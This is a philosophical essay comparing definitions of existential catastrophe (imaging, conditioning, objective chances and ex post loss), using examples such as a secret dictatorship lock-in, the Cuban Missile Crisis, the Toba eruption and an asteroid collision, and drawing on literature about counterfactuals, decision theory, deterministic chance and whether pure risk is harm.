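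The second line of reasoning is backtracking, which goes from a supposed event back to the causes it would have needed, and then forward to other effects of those causes. Lewis accepts that backtracking conditionals can be true in special contexts, and notes that people often mark them with phrases like "would have to have been". Ordinarily, though, people keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. Counterfactual imaging requires this ordinary reading. Without it, the probability from the temporary worlds would move back to permanent ones, and D would again be a catastrophe.

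The past can't stay fixed right up to the event. Lewis gives the example of a match a foot away from the striking surface. If somebody had struck it at noon, it would have started moving a little earlier, because it couldn't have crossed the gap instantly. He therefore allows a short transition period before the event. In Secret lock-in, a forger might work for a few weeks before the public finds the forged plans.

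The ban on backtracking gives the verdict Greaves wants only if the evidence people discover can be misleading. Greaves first introduces D as the event of "discovering that this lock-in has occurred", but when she applies imaging she describes it as the discovery of compelling evidence. The difference matters because nobody can discover that a regime is permanent when it isn't. So if D is the discovery of the lock-in itself, the regime is permanent in every world where D happens. Imaging on D gives D a probability of 1, so it also gives permanence a probability of 1. Expected value then falls from 91 to 10, which makes D an existential catastrophe, contrary to the verdict Greaves wants.

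A defender of imaging can reply that, at the time of the discovery, people only find evidence and become convinced. The lock-in happened earlier, but the strict description of the discovery includes it. This reply is reasonable, but it means that anyone using the definition has to remove from an event's description whatever it implies about the past. Otherwise imaging, like conditioning, counts some discoveries as catastrophes.

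### Discoveries that have effects

So far, D has had no effect on the regime's future. Real discoveries often change what people do, and imaging takes such changes into account.

Suppose that the regime, if it isn't permanent, will fall only because people keep resisting it. Suppose also that evidence of a lock-in, true or false, has an 80% chance of making them give up for good. Before D, expected value is just over 90. Imaging on D gives

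0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 26.2,

which is a loss of 71%. D is now an existential catastrophe, and rightly so, because despair would probably save a regime that people could have overthrown. The dictators could even bring this about deliberately by forging the evidence. With these values, D counts whenever the chance that people give up is more than about 56%.

A discovery can also help. Suppose instead that the lock-in is permanent only as long as it stays secret, and that people who learn how the technology works have a 20% chance of disabling it. If the regime has this technology, D raises the value of the future from 10 to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Imaging on D raises overall expected value only from 92.6 to 92.8, because the regime probably doesn't have the technology, and if it does, people would probably have found out anyway. Conditioning on D lowers it to 34.5, a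 loss of 63%, so the event that gives people their only chance of escape counts as an existential catastrophe. The credence reading has the same problem with the comet that people had a chance of deflecting.

Conditioning can also overlook harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the dictatorship is already crumbling and will fall whatever anybody does, and a 70% chance that it is firm and will fall only if the resistance continues. The leaders of the resistance have good informants, so they are 90% likely to disband if the regime is crumbling but only 1% likely if it is firm. The public knows all this but doesn't know what the informants have reported.

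The public's expected value is about 99.4, since the leaders will almost certainly do the right thing. Let C be the event that the resistance disbands. C would be good evidence that the regime is crumbling, so conditioning on C gives an expected value of 97.7, a loss of less than 2%. Imaging on C keeps the state of the regime fixed and gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, a loss of 63%.

Someone thinking of bribing the leaders to disband would need the second figure, because the bribe would work whatever the informants had reported. The argument that conditioning is harmless doesn't apply here, because it relied on people being unable to selectively prevent bad news, and they can prevent the resistance from disbanding.

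### What imaging has to assume

Imaging relies on facts about what would have happened, and for Lewis these depend on which possible worlds are closest to the actual one. Judging closeness by everyday similarity gives the wrong answers. Lewis discusses an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine about the claim that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. If the button was in perfect working order, the claim seems true, but a world in which the signal fades on its way to the rockets is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. If imaging moved probability to the worlds most like ours in this everyday sense, pressing the button would reduce expected value very little, and hardly anything would count as an existential catastrophe.

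Lewis replies that closeness depends on several things, in a fixed order of importance. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. Next is matching the actual world perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Rough similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters that concern us greatly. The world with the war needs only one small violation, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. The world where the signal fades needs a second, and still doesn't match ours perfectly, because Nixon's memory and his fingerprints on the button remain. Removing every trace would take a large, widespread violation, so the world with the war is the closest.

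The calculation needs violations of natural law because of a puzzle that Gallow (2022) sets out in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. If the laws are deterministic, two worlds that obey them can't share their whole past and then differ today. So when we suppose that somebody had acted differently, we seem forced to change either the past or the laws.

Lewis's solution is contested too. Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that the ranking doesn't keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases. Making a tiny change to the world after an egg has fried, then following the laws backwards, may lead to a completely different past. A single small violation could therefore produce a world that matches ours perfectly from then on but has a different history. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, defends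 an analysis that allows conditionals about both earlier and later times. Such a view would need a separate ban on backtracking.

The definition can stand despite these disputes, because Greaves stipulates the ban rather than deriving it from a theory of closeness. Lewis describes a simple method that does the same. It keeps the actual past until shortly before the event, makes the smallest change that lets the event happen, and then lets events follow the laws of nature. He rejects this as a general theory because it can't handle time travel or undated suppositions, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". Neither limitation matters much for takeovers and comet impacts.

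Imaging also needs chances. If the dictatorship's generals turned against each other tomorrow, there might be a civil war, a new dictator or free elections, and Greaves's rule divides the probability between these outcomes according to their chances. An evaluator who doesn't know the chances can average over what they might be, but the chances must still exist. This requirement weakens one of Greaves's reasons for preferring the definition. Her main alternative uses changes over time in objective chances, and she finds it unhelpfully complicated because one has to choose the level of description, such as psychology or social science, that supplies them. The imaging rule also needs a source for its chances, and fundamental physics is unlikely to provide useful ones for how generals would behave.

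### How much depends on causal decision theory

The model for imaging comes from Newcomb's problem, so someone who would take one box may wonder why they should accept imaging. Greaves calls the two-box answer only "arguably" right. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem proves this. Other theories, including functional decision theory and cohesive decision theory, also recommend taking one box.

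*Causal Decision Theory is false* goes further with a case where the causal theory recommends a bet that is certain to lose. Suzie must bet on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays $9 more whether or not P is true, so the causal theory recommends it. But P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2, so she loses $1 if she takes Bet 1 and wins $1 if she takes Bet 2. This resembles the strict version of D, because in both cases the event guarantees something about the past, and treating the past as independent of the event gives a result that can't be true.

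Another defence of conditioning is that the two theories rarely disagree about ordinary choices. Suppose a hidden lesion causes both a disease and a craving for eggs, while eggs themselves are harmless. Eating eggs is then evidence of the disease, so conditioning seems to count against eating them. But people who notice the craving already have that evidence, and eating the eggs adds nothing to it. Lewis calls this the Tickle Defence, and objects that people don't always know their own desires that well. Even if the defence works for eggs, it can't help with Secret lock-in, because the public has no earlier sign like the craving and D is the first clue.

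Accepting the imaging definition doesn't require accepting causal decision theory. The definition concerns events that *cause* a loss of expected value, and people who take one box in Newcomb's problem can agree that doing so doesn't cause the million dollars to be there. They can also agree that D doesn't cause the lock-in. But evidential decision theory ranks acts by expected value given the act, so the events that count as catastrophes by imaging won't always be the ones that people have most reason to avoid under this theory.

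### The case for conditioning

Conditioning is simpler because it uses only the probabilities the evaluator already has, with no need for closest worlds, small miracles or a rule about backtracking. It also gives the right figure for someone who wants to know what to expect. If people learned only that D would happen next year, and learned it from a reliable source, the expected value of their future would be 18, not 91.

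A defender of conditioning can also answer the resistance example by describing the event more precisely. The harmful event is disbanding *while the regime is firm*. Conditioning on this event gives an expected value of 10, so it is an existential catastrophe. Its probability is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.7%, which is the chance that the future goes badly.

By contrast, imaging gives an odd answer about the level of risk in this example. If existential risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe will occur, and simply disbanding is an existential catastrophe, then the public faces an existential risk of at least

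0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277,

or about 28%. Yet there is less than a 1% chance that the regime will last, and expected value is over 99. The figure is so high because imaging assesses disbanding as if it were equally likely to happen whatever the state of the regime, while the 28% comes mostly from cases in which the regime is crumbling and disbanding does no harm.

One way to avoid this is to use the leaders' evidence just before the event. By the time the leaders disband, their informants will have told them whether the regime is crumbling. If it is, imaging on disbanding does not lower expected value relative to their evidence. If it is firm, disbanding lowers expected value from almost 100 to 10. The probability that they will disband in circumstances that make it a catastrophe is then 0.7%, the same figure that conditioning gives for the more precisely described event. But this works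 only because the leaders have good informants. If nobody could tell whether the regime was crumbling, the leaders' evidence would be no better than the public's, and disbanding would count as an existential catastrophe even when the regime was about to fall.

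## Objective chances

Imaging gives the wrong answer about the resistance when nobody knows whether the regime is crumbling. A definition based on objective chances avoids this mistake, because the chances depend on the state of the regime, not on what anyone knows about it. If the regime is crumbling and will fall whatever anyone does, its chance of falling is 1 both before and after the resistance disbands, so expected value doesn't change. If the regime is firm and the leaders were unlikely to disband the resistance, expected value drops from nearly 100 to 10 when they do. There is an existential catastrophe only in the second case, even if nobody ever finds out which kind of regime it was.

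Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose this reading, which defines an existential catastrophe as a large fall over time in expected value, calculated from objective chances. Only the probabilities are objective. One of them said in their LessWrong thread that they had left value subjective on purpose.

### How chances change

*A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (Lewis, 1980) illustrates how a chance can rise and fall. Someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tossing a coin at each fork, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 they have strayed into a bad area and the chance is 26%. After some better turns, it is 78% by 11:45. At 11:49 they reach the centre, and the chance is 100% from then on. If reaching the centre by noon is worth 100 and failing is worth 0, the wrong turns in the first half hour reduce the expected value by 38%, from 42 to 26, however hopeful the walker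 felt at the time.

Lewis shows that later chances come from earlier ones by conditioning on everything that happens in between. Chances therefore change whether or not anybody notices the event or survives it, while an evaluator can condition only on what they learn. This lets us compare probabilities at two times, which didn't work for credences or evidential probabilities. If a comet kills everyone without warning, the chance of a flourishing future falls to 0 even though nobody is left to update their credence.

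Greaves turns this into a definition. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time 1 and a later time 2 if and only if

**E₁[V] − E₂[V] > α(E₁[V] − E₁[V after X])**

where E₁ uses the chances at time 1 and E₂ uses the chances at time 2. The last term comes from imaging the earlier chances on extinction, X. The loss is therefore a fraction of what the future was worth at the earlier time. (The formula printed in the working paper has the later time in its last term, but the accompanying text specifies the earlier one.)

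Suppose the chances before the takeover in Secret lock-in were those of Example B, so expected value was 91. The regime's technology makes escape impossible, so expected value falls to 10 at the takeover. This is a loss of 89%, which makes the takeover an existential catastrophe. When the public finds out a century later, the chance of escape is already 0, so the discovery leaves expected value at 10.

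As with imaging, a discovery can still matter by changing what people do. Suppose a comet is on course for Earth and there is an even chance that anyone will look for it in time. If people find it, they can build the deflection system described earlier, which gives an expected value of 39.2. Before the search, the expected value is 0.5 × 39.2 = 19.6, so finding the comet doubles it.

### The outside observer

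A commenter in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread asked where the objective probabilities come from. The report's author replied that there was a large literature on the problem and that the definition didn't depend on any particular solution. The author's own rough idea was to average over hypothetical observers. The commenter called this garbage in, garbage out, since it is unclear how averaging subjective opinions could produce something objective.

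Secret lock-in shows why this is a good question. If all the hypothetical observers have the public's evidence, the average probability that the regime is permanent is 10%, and expected value after the takeover is 91. If half of them have the inner core's evidence instead, the average is 55% and expected value is 50.5. The average depends on the mix of observers, which the regime itself doesn't determine. The author replied that one would need an objective way of weighting the possible observers, and admitted to not having fully worked out the idea. To define existential risk, the author suggested dropping the word "objective" and imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

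Lewis gives a more exact version of a similar idea. The chances at a given time are the credences a reasonable person would have if they knew only the complete history of the world up to that time and how chances depend on history. This person would know about the dictators' technology, but not how future coin tosses will land. The result is more than an average of opinions, because Lewis requires the person's information to be true and specifies its limits. However, he doubts that anyone could specify "reasonable" credences or a complete theory of chance without already relying on the idea of chance, so his account explains how chance relates to credence without reducing one to the other.

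### Acting on chances nobody knows

The members of the resistance don't know that their chance of success is 0, so a definition based on chances may seem useless to them. The link between chance and action is a rule that Lewis calls the Principal Principle. For any claim A,

**credence in A, given that the chance of A is x and given evidence E = x**

provided that E is admissible, meaning that it bears on A only by being evidence about A's chance. For example, someone who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 50% that it will, even if it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Those results matter only because they suggest that the coin is biased, and this person is already certain that it isn't. A witness's report of how the coin has just landed is inadmissible, because it bears directly on the outcome.

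People who are unsure of the chance should average over the possibilities. In Lewis's example, somebody has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be

0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%.

The same method works for expected value. The public's figure of 91 after the takeover is an average of this kind. The public should use it when deciding whether to keep resisting, even though the expected value calculated from the actual chances is 10.

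On this reading, people use credences to decide what to do and chances to say what has happened. They can also be unsure whether a catastrophe has occurred. With the earlier numbers for the discovery, finding evidence of a lock-in raises the public's credence that the takeover was an existential catastrophe from 10% to about 91%, which is the verdict Greaves wanted.

### If physics fixes the future

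If the laws of physics are deterministic, the complete state of the world at any moment allows only one future. That future always has a chance of 1, so expected value is the value of the actual history and never changes. If a permanent dictatorship is coming, expected value was already 10 before there were any people, and the takeover does not lower it. No event, not even extinction, could then be an existential catastrophe, which is the same result that complete hindsight gave.

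Greaves therefore finds the definition unpromising if it uses the chances of fundamental physics. The definition needs macrotheoretical chances, which belong to a higher-level description of the world, but philosophers disagree about whether these exist. Schaffer (2007) argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. He holds that chance must be connected in the right ways to credence, possibility and laws of nature, among other things, and that intermediate chances in such a world would break some of these connections.

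*Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) sets out, and then replies to, three of Schaffer's arguments that chances in a deterministic world can only be 0 or 1. The argument from possibility is that an event with some chance of happening must happen in at least one possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now. Under determinism, such a world exists only if the event actually happens. The argument from credence is that someone who knew all the laws and the whole history of a deterministic world could work out how a coin will land, so their credence in heads should be 1 or 0, and by the Principal Principle the chance must match it. The third argument is that chances should follow from the laws together with history, and deterministic laws yield only 1s and 0s.

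Glynn replies that laws outside fundamental physics, such as Mendel's laws of genetics, also give probabilities, and that they could hold in a deterministic world. If two pea plants each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green, the chance that their offspring has round, green peas is 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875. The exact arrangement of particles when the plants are crossed may give the same outcome a chance of 1 or 0. Glynn sees no contradiction, because a chance is relative to a level of description as well as to a time. A chance of 0.1875 at the level of genetics doesn't conflict with a chance of 0 at the level of particles, just as 42% at 11:00 in the labyrinth doesn't conflict with 26% at 11:30.

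If so, each of the three arguments fails for higher-level chances when the laws it mentions are at the same level as those chances. Mendel's laws and the history of the plants are compatible with round, green peas and entail that the chance of getting them is 0.1875. Someone who knew only those laws and that history should have a credence of 0.1875 in that outcome.

Physics can't replace these laws either, according to Glynn. Countless arrangements of particles can make up a cross between two such plants, and the laws of physics don't assign a probability to each arrangement, so they give no general probability for such crosses. Mendel's laws do, and his experiments with about 29,000 plants supported them. Greaves agrees with Glynn, arguing that a fair coin has a chance of one half of landing heads in a perfectly good sense, even if physics is deterministic. She thinks theories of politics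 might include similar chances, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Some randomness in fundamental physics would not be enough to save the definition. Glynn imagines that only an extremely unlikely quantum event could stop a particular plant from having round, green peas. The physical chance of any other outcome is then minute, while its chance at the level of genetics is still 0.8125. Similarly, if only an extremely unlikely quantum event could have prevented the takeover, the expected value calculated from physical chances would always have been about 10, and the takeover would hardly have changed it.

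Schaffer would say that the probabilities of genetics and politics only reflect people's ignorance of the details. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent chance*, disagree. They use a formal model of how levels of description relate to argue that higher-level chances remain distinct from epistemic probabilities, even though the lower level fixes all the higher-level facts. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* also defends chances in deterministic worlds, but notes that opponents can translate most ordinary talk of risk into epistemic terms, for example by saying that roundabouts lower the *epistemic* probability of accidents. If supporters of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition made the same translation, the definition would use evidential probabilities, and they would again have to choose between conditioning and imaging.

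### An asteroid on a fixed course

If Glynn is right that chances exist at many levels, the definition has to specify a level, and the choice can change the date it assigns to a catastrophe by centuries.

Suppose two asteroids collide far from Earth, and the direction of the largest fragment depends on details too fine for astronomers to describe. Before the collision, there is a one in a million chance that this fragment will head towards Earth. It does, and nothing can then change its course. It hits Earth 500 years later and kills everyone. For simplicity, suppose also that there are no other dangers and that humanity's last 500 years are worth almost nothing compared with the long future it might have had.

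In astronomical terms, expected value falls from almost 100 to almost 0 at the collision. The existential catastrophe happens then, 500 years before the impact, when nobody on Earth has any reason to suspect it. The impact itself reduces expected value only slightly further.

A coarser description might leave out individual orbits and include only the rate at which large asteroids strike Earth, perhaps one every hundred million years. The collision doesn't change this rate, so the chance of an impact in any given century stays at about one in a million, and expected value stays near 100 until the fragment arrives. On this description, the existential catastrophe happens at the impact.

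The astronomical answer also depends on whether the collision was a matter of chance. If the laws of motion had fixed the fragment's course since the solar system formed, the impact would have had a chance of 1 all along, relative to an astronomical description that included the fragment's position and speed. Expected value would then have been close to 0 throughout human history, so there would be no existential catastrophe at this level of description.

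Whether Secret lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the level of description. Greaves assumes that the correct higher-level description would include the regime's technology and what it makes possible. But a political theory might describe regimes only by features such as their popularity and army size. If 90% of regimes like this one eventually fall, the expected value after the takeover under that theory is 91, the same as the public's figure, and the lock-in doesn't count as a catastrophe.

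If we imagine an outside observer, we still have to choose what the observer knows. An observer who knows the orbits of asteroids will say that the future was lost at the collision, but one who knows only how often asteroids strike will say that it was lost at the impact. In a deterministic world, an observer who knew the complete present and all the laws would know the whole future. "Not perfectly informed" must therefore mean ignorant of some present details or some laws, and we have to choose which.

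### Choosing a level

Greaves sees three possible responses. One level might be privileged for this purpose, the definition might be relative to a level, or we could give up macrotheoretical chances and perhaps return to evidential probabilities. She finds the first two plausible at first sight but says both need more work.

A natural candidate for a privileged level is what Greaves calls "ordinary macroscopic description of the world", which may cover several sciences. Glynn places two sciences at different levels when the things one describes consist of arrangements of the things the other describes, as pea plants consist of arrangements of particles. By that test, geology and economics share a level, and explaining climate change requires both. Astronomy and politics might then share a level too. A full description at that level would include both the asteroid's orbit and the regime's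 technology, so the losses would come at the collision and the takeover.

But a coin's speed and spin as it leaves the thumb are just as macroscopic as an asteroid's orbit, and knowing them exactly could make it nearly certain how the coin will land. Under a description that included them, a fair coin would not have a one-half chance of landing heads, although the fair coin was Greaves's main example of a higher-level chance. Anyone who privileges the macroscopic level must therefore say how much detail the description should contain and explain why it includes the orbit but not the spin.

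If the definition is relative to a level, there is no need to choose between levels. The asteroid catastrophe happens at the collision relative to astronomy and at the impact relative to the coarser description. Greaves already accepts that her evidential definition is relative to an evaluator, so she can't object to relativity alone. But chances at different levels shouldn't count equally in deciding what to do. An astronomer who knows both the average rate of impacts and this asteroid's orbit should use the orbit. Glynn similarly concedes that a person who knew all the laws and the complete history of a deterministic world should plausibly follow the fundamental chances, because the laws and history entail the outcome. More detailed chances therefore seem to override less detailed ones whenever somebody knows both, and in a deterministic world the most detailed chances are all 0 or 1.

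Greaves prefers evidential probabilities with imaging because of this dependence on level, though she doesn't think it's clear which definition is better. Readers who mind the dependence less might reasonably prefer chances, as might those who worry that, with evidential probabilities, there can be no loss once everyone knows the event has happened.

The asteroid example gives her preference some support. Suppose nobody has seen the asteroid, and the evidence gives a 1% probability that an impact will end an otherwise flourishing future. Imaging on the impact lowers expected value from 99 to 0 at every level of description, because everyone dies in every world where the impact happens. The level of description still affects the result of imaging when an event could turn out in several ways. But imaging doesn't require the chance of the event itself, which is what differs between the two descriptions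 of the asteroid.

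## Dangers that pass without harm, and small acts that end in disaster

On the expected-value definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe even if humanity loses nothing in the end. The ex post definition rules this out. Greaves formulates it by dropping the word "expected", so that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Extinction is still the baseline, but the loss depends on how the future actually goes because of the event, not on what anyone had reason to expect. The two definitions therefore differ on dangers that pass without harm and on harmless-looking acts that happen to end in disaster.

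### The Cuban Missile Crisis and Toba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even" (quoted in Greaves). There was no war, so the crisis was not an existential catastrophe ex post. Whether it was one ex ante depends on how bad the war would have been and on the threshold α.

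Suppose that the future was worth 100 before the crisis, and that a war would either have left a future worth 10 or have killed everyone. The crisis then lowered expected value to these figures:

| Chance of war | War leaves a future worth 10 | War means extinction |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 70 (a loss of 30%) | 67 (a loss of 33%) |
| Even | 55 (a loss of 45%) | 50 (a loss of 50%) |

If α is 0.5, the crisis was not an existential catastrophe on any of these figures, because the largest loss is exactly half and the definition requires more than that. If α is 0.4, the crisis qualifies with an even chance of war but not with a one-in-three chance. If α is 0.25, it qualifies in all four cases. At Greaves's other figure of 90%, the crisis would have qualified only if the chance of extinction was above 90%, and a war that left a future worth 10 would not have qualified however likely it was.

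A starting value of 100 is too high for 1962 because it ignores every other danger, but this makes little difference to the percentages. If other dangers reduce the value of a peaceful future to 80, an even chance of extinction still halves the expected value, from 80 to 40. Whether Kennedy was right about the chance of war matters more, because on the objective reading the loss depends on the higher-level chance of war rather than his estimate of it.

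The eruption of Toba, a supervolcano on Sumatra, some 74,000 years ago raises the same issue. When somebody in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread asked for past existential catastrophes or near misses, a commenter suggested Toba and wrote, without giving a source, that about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans had survived. The next person to reply doubted, judging by the world today, that the eruption had caused the loss of most expected value. Someone answered that before and during the eruption there was a high probability P of extinction, which amounts to losing a proportion P of all future expected value. The doubter conceded this, at least "Looking from before the event".

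If Toba's survivors could expect as good a future as before, expected value fell from 100 to (1 − P) × 100, where P is the probability of extinction. At a threshold of one half, Toba was then an existential catastrophe if P was more than 50%. Looking around today is a poor way to find out how large P was, because nobody would be here to look if humanity had died out.

The commenter who gave this answer added that, on some many-worlds theories, value really was lost, because humanity survived "in less measure". On these theories, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the world. The average over outcomes then describes what actually happened, and the ex ante and ex post definitions no longer classify near misses differently.

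### A dictatorship that falls

Greaves's case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* is a version of Example B in which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime. Suppose they overthrow it after ten years and humanity then flourishes. If the future's expected value was 100 before the takeover, it drops to 10.9 when the regime takes power and returns to 100 when people overthrow the regime.

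As things turned out, there was no existential catastrophe, only ten terrible years in a long and good history. But on the expected-value definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the overthrow was an existential eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord borrowed "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of fairy tales. On Greaves's definition, the gain must be at least roughly as large as the expected value that humanity's future already had. The overthrow adds 89.1 to an expected value of 10.9, so it easily qualifies. It would probably also qualify under a stricter rule Greaves mentions, which requires the gain to be many times the existing expected value.

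If the missile crisis had an even chance of ending in extinction, its start lowered expected value from 100 to 50, which is just short of a catastrophe at a threshold of one half. Its peaceful end raised expected value from 50 to 100, a gain equal to all the value humanity could expect during the crisis. Under the first rule, the crisis therefore ended in an existential eucatastrophe without having begun with an existential catastrophe, a result the stricter rule avoids.

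Cotton-Barratt and Ord also count the loss of the last hope of escape from a regime as a second existential catastrophe, because humanity loses most of its remaining expected value. But that is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If a permanent dictatorship is worth 10 and the chance of escape is 1%, the end of hope lowers expected value from 10.9 to 10, a loss of 8%. If the threshold for a catastrophe is a loss of half the expected value, the dictatorship would have to be worth less than about 1 for the second loss to count.

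Eucatastrophes can also happen without an earlier catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest the origin of life, and perhaps the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible example. The condition about inevitability matters, as a simple model of hers shows. Suppose the future would be worth 100 with some development and 10 without it. If the development has an even chance of happening, expected value is 55. Success then adds 45 and failure removes 45, so success is plausibly a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe. If the development is 99% likely, expected value is already 99.1, so success adds only 0.9 while failure removes 89.1.

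However, a failure may not be an event. When life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

Greaves argues that describing the regime's rise and fall as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe captures two facts. On the evidence available at the time, it was worth doing almost anything to avoid the takeover, and its effects then turned out to be far less bad than expected. The ex post definition captures the second fact more simply. It also accommodates the first, because before anyone knows how long the regime will last, there is a 99% probability that the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that preventing such a takeover would still count as reducing existential risk. People who use the ex post definition therefore have just as much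 reason to resist the regime, but while it lasts they can say only that an existential catastrophe has *probably* happened.

### Whether a passing danger is itself a loss

If the regime falls, did humanity lose anything when humanity's prospects collapsed, apart from what people suffered in those ten years? Philosophers of law have debated a similar question about individuals, which is whether someone is harmed by a pure risk, meaning one that never leads to the harm it threatens and that the person never learns about. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe gives the example of a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without the pedestrian noticing.

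Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that a risk like this is itself a harm. According to Rowe, she argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so a risk lowers their welfare even if nothing comes of it. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, holds that imposing a risk might be a wrong but can't be a harm, according to Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a desire-based view like Finkelstein's but acknowledges that Perry's side is dominant. If Finkelstein is right, the takeover did harm beyond those ten years of suffering, which would be a reason to call it a catastrophe even though it failed.

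Rowe sides with Perry, and imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a gun that fires if ball 13 comes up. Beth has pointed the gun at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench. If the risk itself harms Adam, it is hard to say when the harm begins. It can't begin before Beth turns on the machine, because there is no risk yet, or at the draw, because by then the outcome is settled, so it would have to begin while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor can work out from the causes already in place that a different ball will come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine, so Rowe concludes that the risk does Adam no harm. One could object that ordinary people can't make such predictions, but then the risk exists only in their minds, and Rowe thinks a risk that exists only there can't set back Adam's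 interests.

Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that the relevant probability is the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows everything that can be known. This probability, like the temperature, depends on facts outside anybody's mind. The risk then harms Adam from the moment Beth presses the button. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would know that ball 13 won't come up, so Adam was never at risk and Rowe's example fails. This answers the example well, but if perfect prediction is *always* possible, a danger that passes without harm was never a danger. The expected-value definition has the same problem if it takes its chances from fundamental physics and physics is deterministic.

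*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) objects to the view that a risk is itself a harm, equal to the expected harm. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock that does 100 units of harm, and another has a 25% chance of the same shock. On this view, the risk does 50 units of harm to the first person and 25 to the second. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock makes the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. Bowen finds it implausible that the same shock should do less harm to the person who was in more danger.

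Expected value behaves this way. If a comet has a 50% chance of ending a future worth 100, the danger lowers expected value by 50 and the impact removes the other 50. If the chance is 25%, the danger lowers it by 25 and the impact removes 75. These figures measure prospects rather than harm, so the changes along the way have to add up to the final result. A fall in expected value is therefore not an extra harm on top of the one that may follow, and the definition doesn't need it to be. The value function applies to complete histories, and a history in which a crisis passes may be almost as good as one in which it never began.

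The crisis may still have been important. Bowen thinks that playing Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate is morally significant even if the gun doesn't fire, although the risk itself does no harm. Placani goes further and argues that imposing a risk on people in order to hurt them already harms them, because it violates their dignity. But this couldn't explain why a natural danger like Toba was a catastrophe, since a volcano can't violate anyone's dignity.

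The wider literature mostly reserves the word "catastrophe" for outcomes. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* uses "catastrophic risk" for any probability of a catastrophic outcome, and compares several definitions of such an outcome. Martin Peterson defines it as one whose value falls below some threshold, and Richard Posner as one whose harm is so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. On either view, the missile crisis was a catastrophic risk but not a catastrophe. Ralph Keeney's definition ranks risks instead of outcomes, so that a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death.

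The ex post definition is thus closer to how people usually use the word "catastrophe". That is a modest advantage, because "existential catastrophe" is a technical term, and its users can reasonably apply it to a collapse in prospects if that is what they want to track. But they shouldn't claim that the collapse was itself a loss of value.

### Helping someone across the road

The ex post definition has its own difficulty with small acts. In Greaves's example, somebody helps a person cross the road. Such an act can affect which people later exist, perhaps because it changes when the person gets home and whom they meet. Suppose that a century later these changes lead to a permanent dictatorship that would not otherwise have arisen. Helping the person cross then caused the loss of most of the future's value, so ex post it was an existential catastrophe.

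On the expected-value definition, the existential catastrophe was the dictatorship's takeover a century later, not the act of helping. Refusing to help might equally well have led to a dictatorship. If the chance was one in a billion either way, helping made no difference to expected value.

Greaves finds the ex post result "arguably a little strange" but thinks it might be right. It doesn't imply that anyone should spend enormous resources stopping people from helping each other across roads, since nobody can foresee which crossings will end badly. The bigger problem is that existential catastrophes become very common. If a dictator's birth depended on thousands of small coincidences, each of them would count as an existential catastrophe.

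Luck can also make a harm look like a benefit. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses an example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A careless taxi driver has an accident on the way to the airport, and the passenger breaks a leg and misses a flight. The plane crashes soon after take-off, killing everyone aboard. The passenger is better off than they would have been without the accident, yet common sense suggests that the driver harmed them. Perry thinks the right comparison is between the passenger's condition after the accident and their condition before it.

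Comparing people's situation before and after an event is a good way to measure the harm of a broken leg. It is less useful for extinction, because the main loss is a future that people never had, only the prospect of it. A before-and-after comparison must therefore compare prospects, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's version of the expected-value definition does.

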